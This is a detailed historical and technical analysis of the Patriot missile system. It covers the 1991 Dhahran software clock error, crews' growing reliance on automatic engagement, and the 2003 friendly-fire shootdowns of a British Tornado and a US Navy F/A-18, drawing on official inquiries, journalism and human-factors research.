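He traces this to the mode's origins. One of the contractor's engineers told him the company had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to shoot down nuclear missiles. Once someone gave permission to engage, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. That design was reasonable for intercepting warheads at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where it had to distinguish missiles from friendly and civilian aircraft.

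Before Patriot entered service, some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. Hawley worked on studies that supported the opposite view because the software was "brittle," meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The first guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. Under the 1987 U.S. Army manual, operators were to choose the mode according to their unit's standing procedures.

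### From Soviet aircraft to Scuds

Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, operating for only a few hours in one place before moving. Beginning in 1988, upgrades gave it a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Patriot battalions went to Saudi Arabia and later to Israel, where they mostly stayed in fixed positions to defend against Scuds. Nobody had used Patriot against Scuds before. Engineers modified the software six times during the conflict, and crews had to shut their systems down for at least an hour or two to install each change.

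Despite the early caution about automatic mode, crews switched to it for the new mission because, according to Hawley, a ballistic missile engagement was too complex and too short for operators to take part in each step. The Army came out of the war very confident in the result.

That confidence had a weak basis. The Army credited Patriot with shooting down nearly every Scud, but The Register reports that later analysis put the success rate as low as 5 to 10 percent. Even a perfect record against Scuds would not have shown how often the computer might mistake an aircraft for a missile.

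### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the nearby air base, did not fire. Army investigators thought the most likely cause was a software error that grew the longer the computer ran, and GAO confirmed the error by examining the program.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To calculate the range gate, it had to convert that count into seconds, and its registers held only 24 binary digits. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimal, so each conversion was slightly off. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, and GAO put the total error at 0.3433 seconds. The error for each tenth was therefore:

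0.3433 ÷ 3,600,000 = about 0.000000095 seconds.

The gate moved off target in proportion to the running time and the speed of the incoming missile. The last column of the table is calculated from Israeli data, which showed a shift of 20 percent after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (meters) | Shift (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
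| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours of operation. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 meters a second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives for a Scud. At GAO's speed, the gate would have been off by about 575 meters, still far too much for Patriot to track the missile.

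Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, but the crew had no clear instruction to do so. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used recorders, and the data reached the Patriot project office in Alabama on February 11. Officials there assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They released corrected software on February 16 without working out how long a battery could run before it stopped tracking Scuds. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" but gave no number of hours.

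The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on internal Army documents, reports that the corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on February 24. According to GAO's report, it reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Both dates could be right if the software took two days to travel within the country. The article also reports that the technicians sent no alert to operators, which conflicts with GAO's account of the February 21 message, though that message was too vague to help a crew much.

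At Dhahran, the computer looked in the wrong place for a real incoming missile. The battalion's commander, Major Larry Hollars, could see on his own monitor that the Scud was within about 20 miles of the air base and that Alpha Battery's radar was not tracking it. The battery's operators had no target to approve or veto, so the choice between automatic and semi-automatic mode made no difference. Misclassification is a different kind of failure, in which the computer tracks an aircraft correctly but classifies it as a missile and presents it as a target, and correcting the clock did nothing to prevent it.

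### The case for automatic fire

Dhahran also showed how little time a crew has. A Scud at 3,750 miles an hour covers 20 miles in:

20 ÷ 3,750 × 3,600 = about 19 seconds.

A crew must fire early enough for the interceptor to reach the incoming missile. Bertuccelli estimates that an engagement takes roughly 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for the crew to check the target, and 20 to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, during which a Scud travels 52 to 104 miles. Warning from satellites and aircraft helps a crew prepare, but several missiles arriving together would leave very little time for each. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that large missile raids require a high degree of automation. He also warns that operators who distrust the computer too much can prevent it from keeping up with an attack.

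The costs of the two possible errors are unequal too. Bertuccelli estimates that failing to launch could cost thousands of lives, while firing on a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. The losses at Dhahran give a more modest comparison. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real missile. Suppose that a real missile would kill 28 people, that a misidentified aircraft has a crew of two, and that the interceptor always hits. On average, firing saves more lives than it costs if:

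28*p* > 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above about 7 percent.

On those assumptions, a crew should fire even when the computer's label is probably wrong. But the result depends heavily on how well the interceptor works. If it stops only one missile in ten, as in the lower estimates for 1991, but still hits any aircraft it is fired at, *p* has to exceed about 42 percent to justify firing.

It also depends on how much friendly traffic there is. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights and ten enemy missiles pass a battery during a war, and the computer identifies every missile correctly but mislabels one friendly flight in 100 as a missile. It then reports 110 missiles, of which ten are real, so *p* is about 9 percent. Safeguard's designers did not have this problem because they did not expect friendly aircraft at the edge of space.

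The argument for automatic fire is strong for a missile raid in a sky with few friendly aircraft. It is weaker for a single doubtful track, especially if the crew has time to check it, and weaker still for an anti-radiation missile, which threatens a radar and the people nearby more than it threatens a city. The 1987 U.S. Army manual also described decoys, placed 400 to 600 meters from the radar, as a defense against such missiles.

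### How the operator's job changed

Crews came to depend on the computer partly because of automatic mode and partly because upgrades added automation to deal with more difficult threats. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes a change "by degrees" from operators controlling engagements themselves to supervisory control, in which they watched the computer and intervened when it went wrong. Designers left operators whatever tasks the software could not handle and paid little attention to whether people could do those tasks reliably.

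The Army's MANPRINT program was meant to make sure that soldiers could use their equipment. Its reviewers first checked Patriot's controls, symbols and displays, and they kept using much the same methods after the operators' job changed. They also relied on questionnaires, although operators new to an automated function may not know enough to notice its flaws. When tests revealed problems with human performance, program managers tended to treat them as training problems to solve later, and Hawley found that most were never addressed.

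The Army's training did not make up for this. After the 1991 war, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training, and it often put inexperienced soldiers in the battery and battalion control stations, where they would have to judge whether the computer was right. Units practiced fixed drills, and commanders took good results as evidence that a crew was ready to fight. According to Hawley, Patriot's culture stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question." The British inquiry described the crews' training in nearly the same terms.

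The shift to ballistic missiles also changed which skills officers practiced. According to a 2003 briefing from the Army's lessons-learned center, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the Army had for 12 years trained tactical control officers to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied." If Bertuccelli's division of duties is right, these officers were responsible for identification, so the loss weakened the crew's main check on the computer's labels.

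The technology did not make this inevitable. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, compares Patriot with Aegis and points to training, processes and policies as sources of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. According to Hawley, the Army's formal rules offered little protection because officials considered the requirement for "positive human control" satisfied as long as someone was sitting at the console. He concludes that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules.

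His evidence for this is mostly about what the Army taught and rewarded. He gives no count of how often operators accepted or rejected the computer's recommendations before 2003, so how much their behavior changed is uncertain. The direction of the change is clearer, because several parts of the Army's system pushed crews toward accepting the computer's judgment.

### Warnings before 2003

The first warnings came during the 1991 war. Hawley mentions several reports that batteries in automatic mode almost fired on friendly aircraft because of classification or identification problems, but he calls the reports anecdotal and gives no details. Bertuccelli notes that false targets, or "ghosts," also appeared on operators' screens in 1991, and that the simulators did not train crews to deal with them.

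In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automation in air defense and urged the Army's system and training developers to be cautious about automatic mode, but he writes that he "got nowhere." He says a member of the Army's later investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. The paper stayed unpublished until 2005, when a version with two co-authors appeared, so outsiders cannot easily check how specific the original was.

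Evidence also came from sources other than Hawley. Philip Coyle, a former director of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that tests involving several services had revealed communication problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. In a 1995 report, he attributed some of these problems to the services' use of different message formats, terms and methods for matching tracks. The Army's 2003 briefing reported that in exercises in Southwest Asia, the share of aircraft that crews could positively identify "remains too low." Too many queries had overloaded some transponders, and some units lacked continuous access to the shared air picture.

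Those results mattered for Patriot because its computer counted a missing IFF reply as evidence that a track was a missile. An overloaded transponder could therefore make a friendly aircraft look more like a missile, even if the aircraft's equipment was working. A battery without the shared air picture would also have had less information to correct the mistake.

Operational tests had also shown that Patriot's software misclassified tracks. Hawley does not name the tests or say how often this happened. He reports that software upgrades did not fully correct the problem and that developers kept looking for technical remedies, such as more artificial intelligence and ways to recognize aircraft that did not answer IFF. Information about the errors did not reach operator training or the units' procedures. Many users still believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

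Coyle said that identifying friendly aircraft "clearly was not a priority" when the services developed this equipment. The priority was improving Patriot's performance against ballistic missiles, and the Pentagon spent $3 billion on that between the 1991 war and 2003. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the known classification errors, but the Army never tested whether they could, while teaching them to trust the computer.

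## The three Patriot incidents of March and April 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had a narrower task than the system's designers had planned for. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, describes that task as defense against tactical ballistic missiles such as the Scud. Crews could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense. They had no assigned role against aircraft, so a crew following its orders could fire on an aircraft only if it mistook the aircraft for a missile.

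Up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four allied countries deployed for the war. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas that the batteries were defending. Crews fired on all nine. Hawley counts 11 engagements, including the two against friendly aircraft. By that count, 18 percent of engagements were against friendly aircraft, although only about one friendly flight in 20,000 ended in a shootdown.

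IFF was supposed to distinguish the two kinds of track. Government Executive reported that, after the war, the Army's lessons-learned center rated electronic identification of aircraft as having "low reliability."

### False missiles on the screens

Before the war began, some Patriot crews had seen missiles on their screens that did not exist. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes what he witnessed as a Dallas television reporter traveling with a Patriot battalion, the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery. In Kuwait, the battalion's screens showed ballistic missiles where there was nothing, and sometimes where there was a friendly aircraft. Once, soldiers in the operations center were watching an apparent missile from Iraq when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs they had almost shot down a Navy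 F-18.

Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen these false tracks before Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports about them, which he said went to higher command. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the tracks in an exercise, so crews had no way to practice telling them from real ones. A Patriot battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem before the invasion. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody passed the battery's experience on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

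The Army had trained its crews to trust the system, but this battalion had begun to doubt it because of the false tracks. When another unit shot down the first Iraqi missile on March 20, a soldier in the control station at first wondered whether the missile was real. Riggs saw much of this himself, so his account of it is stronger evidence than his later account of the F/A-18 shootdown, which relied on unnamed Army sources.

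### Tornado ZG710

Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were flying the second of two British Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The RAF puts the loss at 2:48 a.m. on March 23, or 11:48 p.m. on March 22 Greenwich time, and accounts use both dates.

The fullest account of the flight comes from the RAF's Board of Inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. Before the engines started, the ground crew checked the Tornado's transponder in the encrypted Mode IV and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked the transponders of departing aircraft logged no fault. But the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered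 any IFF query during the mission.

They thought the transponder's power supply had most likely failed. The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the proper times, but certain power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning, so correct switch positions did not prove that the transponder was replying. Main and Williams could have used the procedure for returning with a broken transponder only if they had known that theirs was broken.

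The Tornado's crew followed the published speeds and heights for the return to Ali Al Salem. The planners who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely range of their missiles. As the Tornado began its descent toward the airfield, its flight path matched a Patriot computer's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

That battery's main task was to protect ground troops, and its crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to contact battalion headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery that had voice and data links. They did not have the wider picture of the air traffic around them. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, which refers to the battery's isolation from its headquarters and does not mean that the computer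 fired by itself.

The battery's equipment for sending Mode IV queries worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. The RAF investigators thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely. The codes would have helped this aircraft only if its transponder fault had affected Mode IV alone, because a transponder without power could not have answered in either mode.

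### The minute before the Tornado launch

The Tornado appeared on the Patriot crew's screen with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, heading directly toward the battery. It did not reply when interrogated. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the missile they fired was a PAC-2, the older of the two types in use, which explodes near its target. It struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men aboard before they could eject.

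McCarthy's (2013) MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, sets the actions of the aircraft and the battery side by side. Its timeline places the IFF query after the computer's classification. The query was a weak check on that classification because the computer had already counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile. The crew repeated a test that the aircraft had just failed, and could learn very little new from the result.

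The crew had two better checks. They could ask another unit, though their makeshift radio link made this difficult, or they could wait. The RAF investigators judged that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. An American HARM flies at about twice the speed of sound, so if a crew spent 30 seconds of its minute watching one, the missile would come about ten nautical miles closer to the radar and the people near it. The published summary does not give the time the crew took.

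Accounts differ on what the screen showed. Riggs's Army sources told him that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile, but elsewhere in the same report he writes that both lost jets appeared as ballistic missiles. The British version is better supported because the investigators had access to witnesses and because it explains why the crew fired in self-defense.

Accounts also differ over who made the mistake. Caplin (2004), then a British defense minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Patriot system and the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British summary fits Central Command's wording better than the minister's, because the computer classified the track and the crew accepted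 the classification.

If the official accounts are right, the crew then approved the shot. Both describe the soldiers as firing, and according to the British one, they had a minute to decide whether to fire. Neither account names the engagement mode. Hawley writes that a precaution introduced after this shootdown let Patriot "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that batteries were already using it. If this battery was in automatic mode, the crew had a minute to stop a launch that would otherwise go ahead. But Hawley was describing practice across many units, while the RAF investigators were describing this crew, so the crew more likely approved the shot.

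Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the loss. The crew had only a minute, but that is longer than this argument suggests. They had time to send an IFF query and watch the track for a while. But their training had stressed speed and trust in the system, and had taught them to recognize generic threats but given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

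### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

On March 24, the day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq. Central Command said that the battery's radar had locked on to the jet, which then fired an AGM-88 HARM missile, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The missile damaged the radar and injured nobody.

The pilot knew that a radar on the ground was tracking his aircraft. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), he was looking for Iraqi air defenses, so he had good reason to expect that a radar tracking him would be Iraqi. The Defense Science Board reports that the attackers believed they were firing on an enemy missile system. Its account carries more weight than the press reports of the first two days because an Air Force officer had briefed its members on that service's friendly-fire investigation.

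On that account, the pilot's mistake resembled the Vincennes crew's more than the Patriot crews'. A radar really was tracking him, and the Vincennes crew was tracking a real aircraft from Bandar Abbas, but he and the crew misjudged whose radar and whose aircraft they were.

Another reading is that the F-16 pilot fired to keep a Patriot battery from shooting the plane down. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the battery had apparently "locked on" and "prepared to fire," and that the F-16's response might have saved its crew. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the military historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that many allied pilots considered Patriot more dangerous to them than any surface-to-air missile Iraq had. Both readings can be true, since the pilot could have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one and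 still have been in danger from it.

It is less clear how much danger the pilot was in. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* also describes the lock as preparation for firing, but Central Command's statement mentioned only the lock. A radar can track a friendly aircraft without anyone intending to shoot it. Given Patriot's task in the war, a battery about to fire on the F-16 would first have had to classify it as a missile, and a lock alone does not show that this happened.

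StrategyPage also claims that the Patriot soldiers had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the consoles to approve or stop a shot, and this incident came closest of the three to a machine acting alone. But StrategyPage gives no source. In Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), an unnamed US defense official explained the lack of injuries more simply, saying that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. The claim about the mortar fire is too weak to support any conclusion about automatic fire.

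### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White flew an F/A-18C Hornet from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In a message quoted by UPI (2003), he wrote that pilots followed "airborne highways" that prevent collisions "and of course steer you clear of the army's Patriot batteries." His father, Dennis White, told Riggs that news of the Tornado shootdown was the only warning the pilots had received about Patriot. Nobody had told them that the system's screens were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

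On the night of April 2, White and another pilot were returning to the carrier after a mission over central Iraq. Central Command first put the loss at about 11:30 p.m., according to Space Daily's *Patriot missile may have downed missing warplane* (2003). Riggs puts it just after midnight on April 2, but may be loosely referring to the same night.

The battery that fired was Echo Battery, from the battalion Riggs had accompanied but had since left. The battery had been the first Patriot unit to cross into Iraq, and it was now protecting the 3rd Infantry Division near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. Before the war, intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads in that area. Its crews were on high alert and had already seen many false missile tracks.

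Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence of events. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command post, known as the information and coordination central, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The three groups of operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile."

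According to Riggs's sources, Echo's crew saw a symbol indicating a ballistic missile that several batteries were tracking. The computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position. To the crew, the track looked unlike any of the false ones they had learned to doubt. The command post's screens also showed a second target nearby, which the system labeled unknown.

All three units were using Patriot equipment, and each learned what the others had reported, so their agreement was weaker evidence than if each had used a different method. On the Vincennes, one man's reading of an IFF code had spread until it appeared to come from several sources. The evidence here was better because at least two radars were involved, but a fault common to the equipment could still have misled everyone.

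Central Command's summary and Hawley disagree about what the radars had detected. According to the summary, operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley writes that the crews were instead responding to a false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference, and that the interceptor detected the F/A-18 only after launch, when it activated its own seeker.

### The order to bring the launchers to ready

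After the Tornado was lost, commanders had left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, according to Hawley. The computer could still classify a track and decide to engage it, but it could not fire until a person brought a launcher to ready status. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

The precaution put a person back into the sequence, but that person controlled whether the launchers were available rather than approving a particular target, as in semi-automatic mode. With a target already waiting in the computer's queue, making the launchers available was the same as permitting the shot.

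On April 2, the tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When a launcher came up to ready status, the system fired. Riggs's sources also described an order to bring Echo's launchers up, which Riggs compares to cocking a gun.

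In the Washington Post's paraphrase of Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. The wording quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* is closer to Hawley's version. In that wording, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status," and two missiles then left the launchers. It adds that someone violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but doesn't explain how.

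The accounts therefore agree fairly well on the order but not on what the officer meant by it. According to Central Command's summary, the command post was under pressure "to quickly launch a countermissile," which implies that its staff intended to shoot. Hawley denies that the tactical director intended to. His account of the director's intent is secondhand but well founded, because the Army asked his laboratory to assess the human factors in both shootdowns and he talked with the leader of the Army's inquiry and one of its technical specialists.

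Paul Scharre, a defense analyst and author of *Army of None*, is not a fully independent check on Hawley. He thanks Hawley for his feedback in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He also wrote the preface to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, in which he attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures."

Recordings might have settled some of this, but according to Riggs none of the battalion's data recorders worked. Soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. The Vincennes investigators could check the crew's memories against computer tapes, but the Patriot side's evidence for the last minutes before White's death is mostly people's memories.

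Echo's crew had one remaining check, a console tab with the track's flight data, which would have shown whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Two PAC-3 interceptors, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it, launched before anyone looked. White radioed that he could see the launches, two white flashes in his night-vision equipment, and tried to evade. According to his father, the missiles hit in less than ten seconds. The ballistic missile disappeared from Echo's screens, and the crew celebrated what they thought was a successful intercept.

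| Step | Tornado, March 23 | F/A-18, April 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the track | Computer: anti-radiation missile | Computer: ballistic missile |
| Check the classification | Crew repeated the IFF query | Operators relied on agreement between units |
| Make a launcher available | Already available | Officer at the battalion command post |
| Launch | Crew, in the official accounts | Computer, once a launcher was ready |
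| Stop the missile in flight | Nobody did | Nobody did |

The crew that fired on the Tornado appears to have approved a specific shot. The tactical director's role in the later shootdown is harder to classify. If Hawley is right, the director unknowingly removed the only safeguard keeping the system from firing, so he authorized the shot in effect but never decided to make it. If he did intend to fire, he approved a machine classification much as the earlier crew had. It is less accurate to say that he failed to stop the launch, because it could not happen until he acted. An Army board later faulted him for not trying to abort the interceptors after launch, but he had only seconds to do so.

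### The crews that held their fire

White's fellow pilot was nearly shot down as well. According to Riggs's sources, the unknown target on the battalion's screens was the other F/A-18, which suddenly appeared as a second ballistic missile. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, received orders to launch. Its officers waited to examine the flight data, and the pilot returned safely to the Kitty Hawk.

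Alpha's crew had the same kind of equipment and had served in the same battalion, but they were farther from the front and had more time. Hawley's account of the new practice suggests that their launchers were also on standby. If so, the crew only had to leave them there, and the precaution that failed at Echo worked at Alpha, where the officers used the delay to check the track.

The false tracks continued the next day. Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command post. Its officers had the authority to fire in that situation, but they did not trust the system and held back. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

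These reports come from unnamed soldiers who had an interest in showing that their units could learn, but they are plausible. They suggest that Patriot crews did not always do what the computer recommended. Both times the crew had a reason to doubt the screen. Alpha had time to look at the data, and 15 missiles arriving together near one battery may have been hard to believe.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the war, barred crews from engaging anything, even in self-defense, without specific permission from its controllers. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask. There were no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to shoot at, so no Patriot fired again in the campaign and the new rule was never tested in that situation.

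## What the inquiries concluded about Patriot

An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated the Tornado shootdown in parallel with US Army investigators and exchanged evidence with them. US Central Command issued findings on the Tornado in May 2004 and on the F/A-18 that December. A Defense Science Board task force that met between August 2003 and June 2004 assessed Patriot's overall performance in the war and whether the Army could build the lessons into Patriot and its planned successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS).

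Another investigation focused on the soldiers at the consoles. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how his branch had reached the point where such losses were almost inevitable. Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading the investigators' documents, interviewing people around the base and watching crews train.

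Much of this work remains secret. The Pentagon released only a short summary of the task force's report, in January 2005. The Army's boards of inquiry also wrote secret reports, from which Hawley quotes a few phrases.

| Inquiry | Subject | Main explanation | View of the crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Board of Inquiry | Tornado | Eight contributory factors | Followed the rules for self-defense |
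| Central Command | Tornado | Failed transponder | Not negligent |
| Central Command | F/A-18 | Units reinforced each other's mistake | No disciplinary action |
| Defense Science Board | Patriot in the whole war | Poor IFF, poor data sharing, too much automation | Trained to trust the software |
| Army Research Laboratory | Human performance in both shootdowns | Automation added without regard for operators | Mostly did what the Army had taught them |

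### The Tornado: eight factors or one

The RAF investigators named eight contributory factors and did not rank them, according to the Ministry of Defence. Five concerned Patriot: its criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules for engaging them, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's faulty transponder, route and airspace planning, and misleading instructions for aircrew flying without IFF. Caplin told Parliament that the shootdown, like most aircraft accidents, had no single cause.

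Central Command emphasized the failure of the Tornado's transponder, which its officials said had resulted in the misidentification, according to the American Forces Press Service. They found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and they disciplined nobody.

The two accounts agree on the transponder, but Central Command's does not explain why a single fault was enough to get the aircraft shot down. Some transponders are bound to fail in a large air campaign; if one in a thousand failed in flight, 41 of the war's 41,000 coalition flights would have returned without a working one. The RAF investigators thought the remaining safeguards failed for two reasons. The missile criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, and the rules of engagement were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft once the computer had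 mislabeled it.

The investigators also found that the Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights, and they faulted the planning behind the route. These findings cast doubt on an early report that the crew had contributed to the accident. In July 2003 Government Executive wrote that the aircraft had reportedly failed to re-enter Kuwait through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft.

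The Board made 12 recommendations, of which the Ministry published five. These included research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail, closer coordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations, and sending the full report to the American investigators. The head of RAF Strike Command added that a control authority should query every aircraft's IFF after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should come on in every kind of failure. The published recommendations did not include narrowing the US Army's missile criteria. British liaison officers at Central Command were to follow up on what the Americans did after their own report.

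### What Central Command left unexplained

Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its conclusions on the F/A-18. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that its commander, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review of the findings, and that she did not know the outcome. The published summary described how the crews of two batteries and a command post had strengthened one another's belief that a missile was incoming. It did not explain how operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

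Central Command planned no punishment, although NBC News reported that it had found a breach of launch procedures. Dennis White, the pilot's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

On the day Central Command released the summary, the Army published the results of its own investigation. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) begins with Patriot's nine successful intercepts in nine attempts and calls the two shootdowns "unfortunate incidents." It refers readers to Central Command for the causes and does not explain why the F/A-18 was labeled a ballistic missile.

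### The dispute over false tracks

One possible explanation is that the missile on the screens was a false track produced by the radars. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command raised this possibility while Central Command was still investigating. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the command wrote that the mass of electronic equipment on the battlefield had caused signals to interfere with one another, which could have contributed to the shootdown of an American fighter. It recommended a study of the interference and new tactics to deal with it.

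The MIT physicist Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed a specific mechanism. A radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo of its pulse. Suppose two Patriot radars in the same operating mode are tracking one aircraft. The second radar's pulse also bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly late. If the first radar treats this pulse as its own, it calculates a second object in the same direction but farther away. For a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the example in Postol's slides, the extra distance is:

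300,000 km per second × 0.0001 seconds ÷ 2 = 15 km.

The radar divides by two because it treats the pulse as having traveled out and back. Because the radar is aimed upward, a point farther along the same line is also higher. If the aircraft is crossing the radar's view, the false object sweeps through the same angle at a greater distance, so it seems to move faster. Postol argued that, for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the false object's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a ballistic missile.

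His slides show that this could happen but contain no radar recordings from the night of the shootdown. He had to estimate the batteries' positions, partly from an Army briefing slide. The idea fits some of the F/A-18 evidence, since crews saw the aircraft as a ballistic missile in an area with several Patriot radars. Crews had seen false ballistic missiles before, as Riggs reported from Kuwait.

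One weakness of this hypothesis is that several units thought they were tracking the same missile. In the two-radar case, each radar would normally place a false object at a different point, since each has its own line of sight and receives the other's pulse with a different delay. Careful track matching would have exposed the disagreement. But the Defense Science Board found that American air defenses were bad at matching tracks from different sensors, so this objection doesn't rule out the hypothesis.

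Postol concluded from data in a report's appendix that the missile detected in the Tornado shootdown was also a "ghost," and said of the Pentagon's account that "every one of these claims is false," according to Dawn's *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane*. His case is weaker for the Tornado because his slides model false ballistic missiles, while the crew that fired on the Tornado saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile. RAF investigators, who had the aircraft's data recorder, found that its flight path met the criteria for that classification as it began to descend. Central Command and the Ministry of Defence both maintained that Patriot had misclassified an aircraft whose transponder had failed.

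The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes similar trouble with false targets in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot radars picked up stray signals from radar planes, jamming pods on fighters, airport radars and communications equipment. Software changes and makeshift shrouds over the backs of the radars eventually solved that problem. This history makes it less surprising that interference could produce a target, but it does not confirm Postol's mechanism, because the 1991 signals came from other kinds of equipment.

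A working transponder would probably have saved the Tornado, but it might not have saved the F/A-18 if the radars were showing that aircraft in the wrong place. The transponder's reply would have come from the aircraft's true distance, while the track on the screen was several miles farther away.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

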